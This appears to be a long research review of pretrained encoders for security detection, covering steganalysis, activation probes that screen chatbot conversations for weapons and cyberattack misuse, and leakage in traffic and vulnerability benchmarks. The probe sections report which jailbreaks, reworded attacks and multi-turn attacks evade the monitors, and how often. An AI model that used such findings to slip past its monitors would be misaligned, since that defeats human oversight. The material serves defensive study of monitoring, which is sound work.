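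Yousfi and colleagues had proposed that explanation in 2020. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs from many cameras, processed in many ways, and content-adaptive methods put their changes in textured areas. A network that has already learned what textures and noise normally look like should then need fewer examples to detect something added to them. But Butora and colleagues used the same images, including the stego copies, for the step-size task as for steganalysis, and the errors at quality 75 were 0.0906 and 0.0573. Seeing varied images may help, but it can't explain that difference.

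Pretraining also makes the network easier to train, and here the evidence for pretraining on object recognition is better. When SRNet starts from random weights, it has to adjust millions of them to find a very faint signal, so researchers pair covers with stego copies. After any of the three pretraining tasks, SRNet could learn to detect J-UNIWARD at a payload of 0.4 without this pairing. It needed 100 passes through the data, compared with 400 from a random start.

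The smallest EfficientNet depended on pretraining even more. Butora and colleagues could not train it for steganalysis on ImageNet from random weights, so they started with its object-recognition weights. Pretraining probably explains much of the success at ALASKA II because it gave the teams a workable starting point for large networks that might otherwise not have trained, even if object-recognition features were not especially suited to the task.

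Easier training is only a partial explanation, however. SRNet pretrained on object recognition still needed the pairing to learn a harder hiding method and to detect J-UNIWARD at half the payload. At JPEG quality 95, the small EfficientNet with object-recognition weights never did better than guessing. Steganalysis pretraining worked in all these cases.

How closely the two tasks are related best explains the final accuracy. The MiPOD result suggests that SRNet did not just learn patterns specific to J-UNIWARD, the method used in both the pretraining and the main test. A larger test, in which Butora and colleagues trained the detector on seven other hiding methods and tested it on five further cases, either new methods or smaller payloads, supports the same conclusion. Steganalysis pretraining reduced the miss rate in all five. It also helped with six of the seven methods used in training,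 but gave slightly worse results on the simplest, which ignores image content.

The pretraining task can be easier than the real one. Liu and colleagues pretrained their own detector on ALASKA II images and then trained it to find J-UNIWARD messages with a payload of 0.2. The error was 0.1823 when the pretraining messages had the same payload, and 0.1492 when they had a payload of 0.5. The stronger signal from the larger payload apparently helps the network learn what to detect. They don't report the result without pretraining, so the experiment shows which pretraining payload worked better but not how much pretraining helps.

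The choice of pretraining hardly matters when there is enough data for the final task. When Butora and colleagues trained SRNet on ALASKA II, it scored 0.9213 after pretraining on object recognition and 0.9219 after pretraining on steganalysis. In the 2020 study, SRNet trained from random initialization had scored 0.9227. These small differences mean little because the training details differ between the studies, but ImageNet pretraining did not give SRNet the advantage that EfficientNet-B7 had. That advantage must have depended on EfficientNet-B7's design and size, perhaps in combination with pretraining.

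### Steganalysis in 2025 and 2026

Image encoders have changed enormously since these studies, but steganalysis has changed less. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, from December 2025, still describes SRNet as a widely adopted baseline, and recent detectors still rely on ideas from before ALASKA II.

One example is PENet+, a detector that An, Kim and colleagues (*PENet+*, 2026) designed to need little computing power. Its first stage has 31 fixed high-pass filters selected from a standard set of 62. The layers after these filters use a design borrowed from MobileNetV2, a general image classifier for phones, but not its pretrained weights. The researchers trained the detector from scratch on 4,000 covers from ALASKA II. At the higher of two payloads, the medium-sized version detected J-UNIWARD with an average accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 77.5% for its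 larger predecessor, PENet.

An and colleagues kept the filters fixed because accuracy had stayed near 50% when PENet's designers let training adjust them. A network can fail to learn this task even if it starts with suitable filters, which again suggests that a good start matters because training is difficult.

Sun and colleagues tested eight detectors, all built for steganalysis, and argue that general image-classification networks are poorly suited to such weak signals. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with ALASKA II, where fine-tuned classifiers won, but it fits the ResNet results better and may well be true of frozen features.

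Their detectors did extremely well on familiar material. On images hidden in ALASKA II covers, the detector StegNet averaged an F1 score of 0.996, where F1 accounts for both missed stego images and false alarms and a perfect score is 1. But these messages were easier to find than J-UNIWARD's because neural networks had hidden whole images or long texts in the covers. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports that older, hand-designed features were enough to detect all but one of the neural methods it examined with over 99% accuracy.

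Sun and colleagues found that the detectors' performance collapsed on unfamiliar images or hiding methods. Steganalysts call the problem with unfamiliar images cover-source mismatch. Cameras and editing software leave their own patterns in an image's noise, so a detector trained on one source can mistake another source's normal noise for a message, or miss a message within it. Even a small difference in JPEG quality setting between the training images and the tested images can lower accuracy considerably.

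Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, adapt the training images rather than relying on the variety of sources in ImageNet pretraining. Their method, TADA, passes raw photographs through a small filter that imitates the editing behind the suspect images. It adjusts the filter until the noise in the two sets has similar statistics, and the steganalyst then trains a detector on the filtered photographs. Fitting the filter's two parameters takes only a few hundred unlabelled suspect images. They report substantial gains over training on a mix of many sources or on the closest existing source. As with SSAFE's modern photographs, using the right training images can matter more than using a better network.

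Noise in a few pixels can also cause false alarms. In *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) studied untouched images that SRNet and other detectors confidently labelled as containing hidden messages. They looked for pixels where the camera's random noise resembled an embedded change, and altered those pixels by one grey level. Correcting relatively few pixels made the detectors classify the image as clean, and adding similar outliers to other untouched images triggered new false alarms. A useful steganalysis feature must therefore respond to changes of one grey level in scattered pixels, which is very different from what a general encoder normally needs.

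### Do modern encoders keep enough detail?

Some general encoders keep traces of image processing that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of 47 frozen encoders to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had received. With the best encoders trained on images and text, the group that includes CLIP, accuracy exceeded 80%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

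Encoders trained on images alone, including DINOv2, generally did worst. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because their training distorts images and teaches the encoders to ignore the distortion. If so, the best encoder for steganalysis may differ from the best one for AI-generated images, where DINOv3 did so well. Success with recompressed images is only weak evidence about hidden messages, because recompression affects nearly all of an image in a consistent way, while a hidden message makes scattered changes of a single step.

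Direct tests of vision foundation models on steganalysis appear to be rare. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) reports one such test, of a CLIP-based classifier on 10,000 generated images with hidden messages and 10,000 without. The classifier's AUC was 0.5039, no better than guessing. This result is almost no evidence about CLIP's ability to detect hidden messages, because the hiding method was designed to be undetectable and Xu-Net, a network built for steganalysis, also failed.

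A more informative test would use ALASKA II to compare SRNet with three versions of DINOv3 or PE, one with a linear probe, one fine-tuned and one trained from scratch. The images would have to stay at their original size, because shrinking them could remove most of a hidden message before the encoder receives it. CLIP's standard preprocessing, for example, shrinks a typical photograph to 224 pixels on its shorter side, which blends neighbouring pixels much as average pooling does.

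## Detecting misuse from a language model's own activations

Companies that run chatbots want to catch requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They can train the model to refuse, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to answer anyway. Many companies therefore add a classifier, often a second language model, to check each conversation.

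Running a second model on every message is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the example of screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raises running costs by about a quarter. They tested a cheaper option, a probe on the chatbot itself. The chatbot already computes the features the probe needs when it processes the conversation, so getting them takes almost no extra computation, whereas an image detector has to run an encoder specifically for this purpose.

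### From activations to a warning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers depend on the token and everything before it, so they can carry information about the whole conversation so far. A linear probe can score them as it scores an image's features, without changing the model's answers.

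An image encoder usually gives a probe one list of features, but a long conversation gives it thousands, and the engineer has to choose how to combine them. Cunningham and colleagues compared three ways, training on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons:

- Average the activations over the whole prompt and score the average.
- Score every token, keep a running average that favours recent tokens, and use the highest value it reaches.
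- Add a question at the end asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and score the last token.

The probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier tested, probably because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. The other two probes performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

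They also retrained the model's last layer as a classifier while sharing all the earlier layers with the chatbot. This performed as well as a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers didn't clearly improve the results, which suggests that the shared layers already supplied most of the useful information. But the red-team attacks in the test targeted other classifiers, so the results don't show how well the probes would withstand a direct attack.

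### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic developed the idea into a system for live traffic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026). The system checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe scores the user's prompt and also the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

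At each token, the probe joins the activations from all the layers into one long list and scores it. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed layers.

A single odd token can get a high score by accident, so training uses the average of the latest 16 scores. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of harm of about 0.20. The high-scoring token alone would have given more than 0.99. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because a running average needs only one stored number.

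Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the conversation token by token. A harmful conversation may begin with the same innocent chemistry question as many harmless ones. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that question, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

The researchers therefore give each position *t* in the conversation a weight that depends on its smoothed score *z̄*ₜ:

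weight at *t* = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / (sum of exp(*z̄*/*τ*) over all positions)

They set *τ* to 1. If three positions have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

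### What the probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate classifier has to run a whole model. Using the common approximation of two operations per weight for each token, a classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times the probe's 377 thousand. The exact architecture makes little difference, because doubling the number of layers would still leave the probe using less than 1/10,000 of the classifier's compute.

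By the same approximation, the 27-billion-weight chatbot needs about 54 billion operations per token. The separate classifier would add about 15% to that, and the probe less than 0.001%.

The full system uses more compute than the probe alone because it is a cascade. The probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

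Because the probe's alarms trigger a second check instead of a refusal, engineers can set its threshold low. Many false alarms are tolerable, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the better classifier.

### Attack success and refusals

The researchers first tested the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information. The attempts came from red-teamers, people whom Anthropic invites to attack its systems, and the training data included none of these red-teamers' conversations. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it.

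The probe nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier and beat a classifier about a third of Haiku's size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. This would barely show in the WildChat figure, because most ordinary chats aren't about science.

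Red-teamers then attacked complete systems, trying to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
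| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had one serious attack in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But one attack is too few to show that the system is more robust than the cascade without a probe. At that cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger.

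The 0.050% refusal rate includes every refused query, even any that deserved refusal, so false refusals are at most one query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first system, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.050% rate is also higher than that of the cascade without a probe.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

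Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder for a probe to detect, because attackers and security engineers often ask nearly the same questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect such requests. They tested the probes on types of input unlike the training data, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

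The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers simply asked it to classify each prompt. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The rolling probe does the same within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score.

| Error | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
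| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by an AI model missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

All three probes used the same activations and were trained without very long prompts. The 99% failure therefore came from how the first probe combined the activations, and a better design fixed it. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

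Relying on the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a falsely high score. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The rolling probe still missed many multi-turn and reworded attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on these. A cascade in which the probe classified the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower overall error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A cheaper setting of the cascade still outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

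Attackers can also target the probes, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

### Surface cues and unfamiliar inputs

These failures raise the question of whether a probe detects harmful intent or only the style of its harmful training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly detect style. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections, in one case from 99.5% to 29.0% with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

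They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each test prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them, so they had clearly learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

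A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training set, usually scoring above 95%. So the probes could do well on the training task without learning to recognize harm. This is strong evidence against judging a probe by its score on such data, but the activations may still contain better information.

Probes' performance drops less on unfamiliar datasets when their training data is more varied. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones, and across four models the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, didn't eliminate the drop. But at the same false-alarm rate, the probes beat several text-based safety classifiers at detecting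 malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents and other material a model reads.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic data to detect conversations in which a bad answer could have serious consequences. The probes also worked on real medical and mental-health text. They ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the compute. With false alarms limited to 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. Adding just 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its ranking.

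Adding harmless training examples doesn't always stop a probe from flagging harmless text that contains alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, point out that the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe was trained on plenty of harmless scientific text but still produced false alarms on technical terms. They attribute this to the weighted loss, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one suspicious phrase is no longer enough to trigger it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong existing probes.

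Changing the text before the probe scores it can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, then probed the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. With Llama, asking for the labels "malicious" or "benign" added 3.8 points, while the meaningless labels "A" or "B" added 3.6. The AUC gain therefore came mainly from asking the model to classify, although the meaningful labels helped when the false-alarm limit was strict.

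### Scaling laws for probes

Results from different datasets are hard to compare, and many public safety datasets are so easy that a probe almost reaches its best score with 32 examples. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of a request for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes and a request for one that makes stage money. Such pairs make it much harder for a probe to rely on the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found.

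They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples, and measured the error as 1 − AUC. With a million examples, the error fell steadily as models grew. For seven Qwen2.5 models, the probe from Constitutional Classifiers++ had this error when judging whether factual statements were true:

*E*(*N*) = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

Here *N* is the model's size in billions of weights. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error requires a model about 23 times larger. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion).

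With fewer examples, the error is higher:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

*D* is the number of examples, and 0.5 is the error from guessing. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 examples and 0.10 with 100,000. More examples would barely help, because the lower limit on this model's error is just under 0.10. Larger models approach their limits with fewer examples.

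The same form fitted the other tasks, including harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the other model families, but with different constants. The error fell much more slowly in some families, by only 7% per doubling for Ministral-3. A safety team therefore has to test several smaller models in a family before it can predict the next one's error. When Wu and Wei did this, 72% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Such predictions are useful for planning, but 0.02 is a large margin when the error is about 0.06.

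The laws can also help in choosing a probe. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, they predicted that a simple probe on the last token would outperform the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe until the number of examples reached 9,300, after which the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe would be better. The measured crossover was at 9,100 examples.

These results support the idea that better general features make better detectors, since a probe improves as the model it monitors grows. However, the main experiments used base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. A smaller test on chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 showed a similar trend and lower errors. The formulas describe average ranking on fixed datasets and don't predict how well a probe will withstand someone trying to evade it.

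### Does the monitor need the original activations?

Activations might also reveal things about a model's behaviour that its text does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training monitors to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small LoRA additions to the model, which are more powerful than linear probes. Some used activations from the original conversation, while others used activations produced when the same model processed an altered version, such as the same text in a different chat format.

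The original activations gave the best results every time, but their AUC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. Most of the useful information could therefore be obtained by processing the text again. For these tasks, the main benefit of the original activations is that the chatbot has already computed them.

Detection may even work with activations from a model other than the one being monitored. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that detects when an AI agent has encountered planted instructions. On transcripts from other models, it did about as well as probes trained on those models' own activations. Someone without access to a commercial model's activations could therefore run its transcripts through a small open model, though this would require extra processing.

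## The case that much reported transfer comes from flawed tests

A detector built on a pretrained encoder can score well even if the pretrained features are useless. The test answers may have leaked into the training data, or the network may learn everything it needs from the labelled examples during full fine-tuning. Linear probes on frozen image encoders avoid the fine-tuning problem, but many other security detectors don't. The sceptics' best evidence comes from encrypted network traffic.

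### What an encoder can read in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a network connection carries, but network operators want to know which website or application it belongs to, and security teams want to know whether malware opened it. Every packet has visible headers containing addresses, sizes and counters, and a connection usually begins with a partly readable handshake, in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt.

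Several research groups have pretrained encoders on unlabelled network traffic. ET-BERT treats a packet's bytes as text and is trained to predict hidden ones. YaTC and NetMamba arrange the bytes like the pixels of an image. netFound uses header fields and timing but not the encrypted content. After full fine-tuning, some of these encoders have identified websites and applications with up to 98% accuracy.

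Some researchers suggested that their classifiers find patterns in the encrypted content itself. That would be alarming, because good encryption produces bytes that look random. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that under TLS 1.3, the current standard for web encryption, encrypted content reveals only its length.

They also checked whether the traffic in popular benchmarks was encrypted. In ISCX-VPN, 98.9% of sessions used none of the encryption protocols their script looked for. In USTC-TFC, which mixes malware with ordinary applications, the figure was 94.7%. The script may have missed less common kinds of encryption, but the shares are so high that many results on "encrypted" traffic probably depend partly on readable text.

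### How a connection gives away its own label

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the high scores to how the data was split. Researchers who classified single packets had shuffled all the packets before dividing them into training and test data, so packets from the same connection ended up in both.

This matters because TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, numbers the bytes in each connection to keep packets in order. The numbering starts at a random point between 0 and about 4.3 billion. If a connection to one website starts at 3,000,000,000 and sends 100,000 bytes, all its packets have numbers between 3,000,000,000 and 3,000,100,000.

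If some of these packets are in the training data, a test packet numbered 3,000,050,000 almost certainly belongs to the same connection and has the same label. The chance that an unrelated connection starts in that range is about 1 in 43,000. Timestamps and the numbers that acknowledge received bytes provide similar clues. A detector in real use can't rely on these clues, because nobody has labelled the other packets of a new connection.

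Zhao and colleagues tested six encoders on TLS-120, a collection of connections to 120 websites. They divided the data in two ways, by shuffling packets and by keeping each connection whole. The table gives the percentage accuracy for single packets. Guessing would score below 1%.

| Encoder | Shuffled packets, fine-tuned | Shuffled packets, frozen | Whole connections, fine-tuned | Whole connections, frozen |
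|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 13.5 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 10.8 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop between the two fine-tuned columns, because Zhao and colleagues also discarded some training data for the whole-connection test to give every website a similar number of packets. But a more direct experiment confirms that the leak matters. When they replaced the byte numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values, the accuracy of the ET-BERT that had scored 97.4% fell to 19.5%.

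### What fine-tuning hides

A separate problem is that ET-BERT's pretrained features were of little use for this task. Even with the leak available, a classifier on the frozen features reached only 17.5%. For 71% of packets, none of the five nearest neighbours in the frozen feature space came from the same website. After fine-tuning on shuffled packets, all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets.

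Zhao and colleagues then replaced ET-BERT's weights with random values, erasing its pretraining, and fine-tuned it on the shuffled packets. It scored 97.1%, almost the same as the pretrained version, so the labelled examples and the leak were enough to produce the famous result. The experiment would have been more informative with whole connections, because pretraining might matter more without the leak.

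The exception in the table, Pcap-Encoder, is Zhao and colleagues' own design. They trained a language model to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is. But much of its success depends on those addresses, which come close to naming the website. When they hid the addresses, its frozen macro-F1 fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. (Macro-F1 calculates the F1 score for each class separately and then averages them, so a rare website counts as much as a common one.)

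LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, did better using hand-picked header fields. It scored 82.4% with addresses and 40.6% without them. *Less is More* (2025) similarly found that decision trees using a simple table of header fields matched ET-BERT and YaTC with far less computing power.

Encoders might do better with several packets from a connection than with one. *Where Do Flow Semantics Reside?* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) reports results for multi-packet input on TLS-120 with addresses hidden. ET-BERT's macro-F1 was 4.6% frozen and 51.5% fine-tuned, and netFound's was 22.9% frozen and 89.7% fine-tuned. The netFound figures match, to the decimal place, those Zhao and colleagues had already published for whole connections, so they probably aren't an independent confirmation.

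The 89.7% score after fine-tuning is respectable because no connection was split between the training and test data. But without the score of the same network trained from random weights, we can't tell how much the pretraining contributed.

### netFound's own results

In *netFound*, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) report much better results for their encoder with its weights frozen. They have since revised the paper to respond to the criticisms above. They pretrained netFound on 4 billion connections from a university campus, which keeps the benchmarks out of its pretraining data. The largest version scored an F1 of 0.81 on ISCX-VPN, compared with the 0.19 that Zhao and colleagues had measured on the same dataset.

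Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Beltiukov and colleagues use weighted F1, in which common classes count for more. Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.95 on an application that accounts for 90% of connections, and 0.10 on another that accounts for the rest. Its weighted F1 is 0.865, but its macro-F1 is only 0.525.

Other encoders also scored higher in Beltiukov and colleagues' tests than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Frozen ET-BERT, for example, scored 0.67 rather than 0.39. Much of netFound's improvement is therefore probably due to an easier test. But an easier test does less to explain why netFound moved from well behind ET-BERT to clearly ahead of it. The two groups may have tested different versions of netFound.

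Beltiukov and colleagues also found a shortcut in Crossmarket, a collection of traffic from 210 apps. Its timestamps were unique to each app. A fine-tuned ET-BERT ranked the right app in its top ten 99.8% of the time with these timestamps and 32.8% of the time without them. netFound scored 65.4% either way because it doesn't use that field. With its weights frozen, netFound scored 45.6%, about twice the score of any other frozen encoder, while random guessing would score about 5%. These features clearly contain useful information, although the ISCX-VPN figure overstates how much.

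### Better pretraining under stricter tests

The poor frozen scores could mean that encrypted traffic contains little that an encoder can learn, or that the early encoders learned poorly from it. Liu, Mao and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (November 2026). They kept connections whole and hid addresses and ports.

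They first measured how much one byte reveals about another. Bytes in encrypted content revealed almost nothing about each other, but neighbouring bytes in the readable parts carried some shared information. They then shuffled bytes in the first five packets of each TLS-120 connection. Shuffling the content of the first packet, which can contain a readable handshake message from the server, reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%. Shuffling the content of the other four packets reduced it only to 89.0%.

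ET-BERT's pretraining task was poorly suited to learning from those readable parts. It reads bytes in overlapping pairs, so the bytes A, B, C and D become AB, BC and CD. If training hides BC, the encoder can copy B from AB and C from CD without learning how bytes relate. Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT with the same network design and training schedule as ET-BERT, but made each token a single byte.

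They also built AlignTraffic, which combines ByteBERT with an encoder that learns how to group bytes. Its training pushes the two encoders to produce matching features for the same connection. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent on TLS-120:

| Method | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 |
| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 |
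| Decision trees on chosen fields | not applicable | 58.5 |

The comparison between ET-BERT and ByteBERT is especially useful because little changed except the pretraining task. The better task more than quadrupled the frozen score. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with FlowSem-MAE, an encoder that treats each header field separately and doesn't try to predict fields that are random by design. Its frozen macro-F1 was 51.3%, and it dropped to 29.8% when they made it predict the random fields too.

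So the sceptics were right about the early encoders, but their results don't show that pretraining on encrypted traffic is futile. The new encoders still do poorly on some tests. On single packets from TLS-120, a fine-tuned AlignTraffic scored 25.0%, while decision trees scored 63.7%. None of the methods exceeded 26% on traffic from the anonymity network Tor, which adds further layers of encryption.

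The gains are also smaller outside the public benchmarks. On a private collection covering 165 applications, AlignTraffic scored 51.3%, while the classifier Liu and colleagues used as an industrial baseline scored 42.4%. When they trained on one region and tested on two Chinese cities, AlignTraffic led by 4.7 points in Xi'an but only 0.7 in Beijing.

### When whole connections are not enough

Keeping connections whole doesn't remove every shortcut. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, give an example from malware detection. The benign traffic in USTC-TFC came from a simulator and the malware traffic from real networks. Most frozen encoders separate the two almost perfectly, but they may be recognising where the traffic came from.

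Sharma and colleagues tested one classifier on two other datasets. The first, 5G Traffic, consists of 75 recordings, each of a single application. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.992 when they split connections at random between training and test sets, but 0.567 when they kept all connections from a recording in the same set. A small decision tree given only the recording each connection came from scored 0.983 under the random split, so the classifier could have scored about as well without learning anything about applications.

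The lower score probably understates what the classifier can do. Some applications had only one or two recordings, so keeping the examples from each recording together put every example of the game Roblox in the test data. The classifier had to place Roblox in the "metaverse" category when its training data included only one other application from that category.

On CESNET-QUIC22, a month of traffic from a national research network, the score stayed at about 0.78 whether connections were split into training and test data at random, by day or by client. It fell to 0.588 when the test data included only servers that were absent from the training data. Splitting by day would not have fixed the test, because the shortcut depended on the server.

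These tests included no pretrained traffic encoder, so they don't directly measure transfer. They do show that splitting data by connection but not by recording or server, as Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, can still let information leak between the training and test sets.

### Vulnerability detection and PrimeVul

The same argument applies to program code. Researchers have fine-tuned code language models, which are trained on large amounts of software, to label a single function (a short named block of code) as vulnerable or safe. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) show that the usual tests badly overstated the performance of these models.

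In most of the large datasets, every function changed by a software update that fixed a known flaw was labeled as having been vulnerable. But developers who repair one function often adjust several others in the same update. In BigVul, a popular dataset built this way, only 25% of the sampled functions labeled vulnerable actually were. The test sets also overlapped with the training data, which contained 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% in CVEfixes, another dataset.

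Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these faults. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function the update changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They removed duplicates, including those that differed only in spacing. They trained on older code and tested on newer code, to match how a real detector would be used.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion weights, on BigVul. It had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's own test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul. This comparison, the most quoted one, exaggerates the effect of a fairer test because the model had learned from BigVul's bad labels. When they trained the model on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%.

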